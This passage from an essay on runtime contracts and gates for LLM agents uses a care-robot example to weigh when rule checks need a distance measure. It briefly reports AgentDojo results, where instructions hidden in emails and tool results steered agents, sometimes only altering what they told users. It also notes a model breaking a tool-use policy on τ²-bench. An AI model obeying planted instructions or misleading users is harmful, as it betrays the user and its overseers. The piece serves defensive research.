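The evidence for the method is thin. The data-centre program contains no LLM, and Song's other case study, on approving product reviews, uses invented numbers to illustrate the procedure. Checking membership in a class is still a sound idea, but someone has to define the class, which is easy for kilowatts and visiting times but much harder for "check each resident's wellbeing".

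### Facts that need judgement

The rest-hours gate works because it uses a timetable. A resident may also be asleep at 14:10, and the caregiver presumably does not want the robot to wake her then. If the rule says "do not enter while the resident is at rest", a sensor or a model has to judge whether she is resting. The gate then guarantees only that the robot will not enter unless the sensor or model judges her to be awake.

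Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties appoint an "expert" to judge conditions that no formula can decide, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The expert can be a particular model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. The system records the verdict so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better answer. This makes the verdict stable for the same evidence, but two differently worded descriptions of the same hotel could still lead to different verdicts.

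Sometimes there is no evidence at all. In another of Song's tests, the demand is 600 kilowatts, one data centre can supply 400, and the record for the other is missing. A program that treats the missing number as zero, a common shortcut, would report a shortage of 200 kilowatts. Song's contract requires the program to answer that the evidence is insufficient. Similarly, a failed bed sensor should not count as proof that the resident is up.

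An agent can also do harm through text that no tool call reveals. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call; some only changed what the agent told the user. The rest led to tool calls with arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

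### What did the caregiver ask for?

A gate can enforce "enter only rooms that this caregiver may send you to" for any phrasing, because the list of permitted rooms does not depend on the request. For "enter only the rooms she asked for", the list has to come from the request itself. If a language model fills in that list and misreads "18" as "19", the gate will block room 18 and allow the robot into room 19.

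Bensalem and colleagues list automatically translating intent and policies into checkable form as an open problem. In ContrAgent, an LLM drafts the rules, and the system translates them back into ordinary language for a person to review. The care robot could do this for each request by reading back "Rooms 12, 15 and 18, before 15:00" and waiting for the caregiver to confirm. After that, the wording of the request would no longer affect which rooms the gate allows. But a busy caregiver might confirm a wrong list, and enforcement cannot repair a wrong agreement, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out.

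Reviewed rules can also be incomplete. Xiao and colleagues replayed their SOPBench contracts on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, and the contracts detected about 75% of the runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to rules that the contracts do not cover.

### Falling back to a weaker contract

Even without a distance, a contract can weaken in steps when its assumption fails. The care home might arrange it like this:

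| What holds | What the robot guarantees |
|---|---|
| An authorised caregiver used a tested wording | The full contract |
| An authorised caregiver used another wording | No entry during rest hours, permitted rooms only, and no visits until she confirms the list |
| Neither | No entry to any bedroom |

"Look in on" now moves the robot down one row instead of freeing it from every obligation. The lower rows contain only promises that a gate can enforce, because nobody has tested how the planner behaves in those cases.

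Georgescu and colleagues show how to find such fallbacks automatically for specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic from which a program can construct a controller efficiently. They start from a specification (A, G) and an observed trace that violates A, and look for a new specification (A′, G′) that meets four conditions:

- The observed trace satisfies A′.
- A′ is weaker than A, meaning that it allows everything A allowed and more.
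- G′ is the same as G or weaker.
- Some controller can meet G′ whenever A′ holds.

This ordering is purely logical and depends on whether one formula allows everything that another allows, not on how much they differ. If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with the stronger guarantee. If the guarantees are equivalent, they prefer the stronger assumption, which stays closer to the original. A weaker assumption covers more situations, but they reason that a repair may weaken the assumption in the wrong direction. After the next surprise, the assumption must then be weakened again, perhaps so far that no controller can keep the original guarantee.

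In each of five case studies, their method found a repair that this ordering ranks above deleting the violated formulas, and the repair kept all the original guarantees. For the bus arbiter, deletion would also have meant giving up a guarantee.

Logical order cannot settle every choice. In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, on the assumption that the two never occur together. If they do, the controller can follow either rule but not both, and neither rule is logically weaker than the other. People know that running the pump could cause an explosion, but the formulas don't include this fact. The care robot would face a similar choice if the rest hours ran past the visiting deadline.

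Logical order also provides no numerical scale, as Georgescu and colleagues point out. An existing measure based on entropy and fractal dimension preserves the order when one formula implies the other, but nobody has shown that its values reflect how much weaker one formula is than the other. The care home's table has the same limitation. An untested "look in on" and a garbled sentence both move the robot to the second row, although "look in on" is much closer to the tested wordings.

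### Soft rules and drift

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) allows temporary lapses. Its contracts contain preconditions, invariants, policies on what the agent may do, and recovery procedures. Invariants and policies can be hard or soft. A hard rule for the care robot might forbid it from entering during rest hours, while a soft rule might require it to speak quietly but allow a lapse if it lowers its voice soon afterwards.

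An agent satisfies a contract in the (p, δ, k) sense if the contract holds with probability at least p, deviations stay within a tolerance δ, and the agent recovers within k steps. (Bensalem and colleagues describe δ and k differently, as setting a confidence level of 1 − δ and a window of k steps, which would be another kind of guarantee.)

Bhardwaj also bounds how far behaviour drifts over a long session. The model is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a quantity fluctuates randomly while a force pulls it back. Drift D grows at a natural rate α, and recovery reduces it at a rate γD. The two balance when α = γD, so the average drift settles at

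D* = α/γ

If drift grows by 0.02 per step and recovery removes a tenth of the accumulated drift per step, D* is 0.2. The theorem requires γ > α, which keeps D* below 1. It also assumes that the agent drifts in this way. The model suits gradual changes, such as a tone that becomes too casual, better than single errors, such as a wrong payment.

This framework still uses a distance. Its drift score combines a shortfall in following the rules with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how much two probability distributions over the agent's actions differ. If an agent switches between two equally good search tools, its score can rise even though nothing has gone wrong.

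Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but an agent without a contract has no rules to check its actions against. The more informative results are that compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100% and D* stayed below 0.27. The most capable models recovered every time, but the recovery rate was as low as 17% across the full set, so an operator would have to measure γ for their own model.

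Bensalem and colleagues call this an initial step towards robust contracts and say that a quantitative robustness theorem remains open. The drift bound is not such a theorem, because it depends on α and γ and not on how badly an assumption fails. If the caregiver uses an unfamiliar phrase, α might stay the same or rise sharply, and the bound gives no way to tell which. A robustness theorem would have to bound the loss in terms of the size of the departure from the assumption, and measuring a departure in wording again requires a distance.

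### What a distance would add

As with physical signals, a yes-or-no check doesn't show when a case only just passed. The rest-hours gate could easily report the minutes to spare, because the distance between two times is already defined. A check on payees has no such distance to use.

Such a check also does not separate trivial breaches from serious ones. Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to recorded customer-service runs from τ²-bench and counted a task as reliable only if all four attempts succeeded without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three domains. In 97–99% of its otherwise successful runs, it had written to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. Without that one rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. Weighting the rules would have shown this difference, but the weights would amount to a simple graded measure of behaviour.

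For the care robot's contract, the need for a distance varies from clause to clause:

| Clause | What a gate can do | What a distance would add |
|---|---|---|
| No entry during scheduled rest hours | Enforce it for every wording | A warning when little time is left |
| Only rooms this caregiver may choose | Enforce it for every wording | Nothing |
| All three visits before 15:00 | Remind the robot and report a missed visit | A limit on how much a rewording can cost |
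| Water exactly where the check finds a need | Block unneeded deliveries, but not force needed ones | A limit on how many deliveries a rewording can cost |
| A proper check of each resident's wellbeing | Enforce only what a judge can decide | A scale from a thorough check to none |

A distance is therefore unnecessary when a rule forbids something, a program can check the relevant facts, and the robot can always safely wait or ask for help. For the duties, which require the robot to do something, tests give only averages, and limiting the loss for an untested wording would take both a distance and a proven bound κ.
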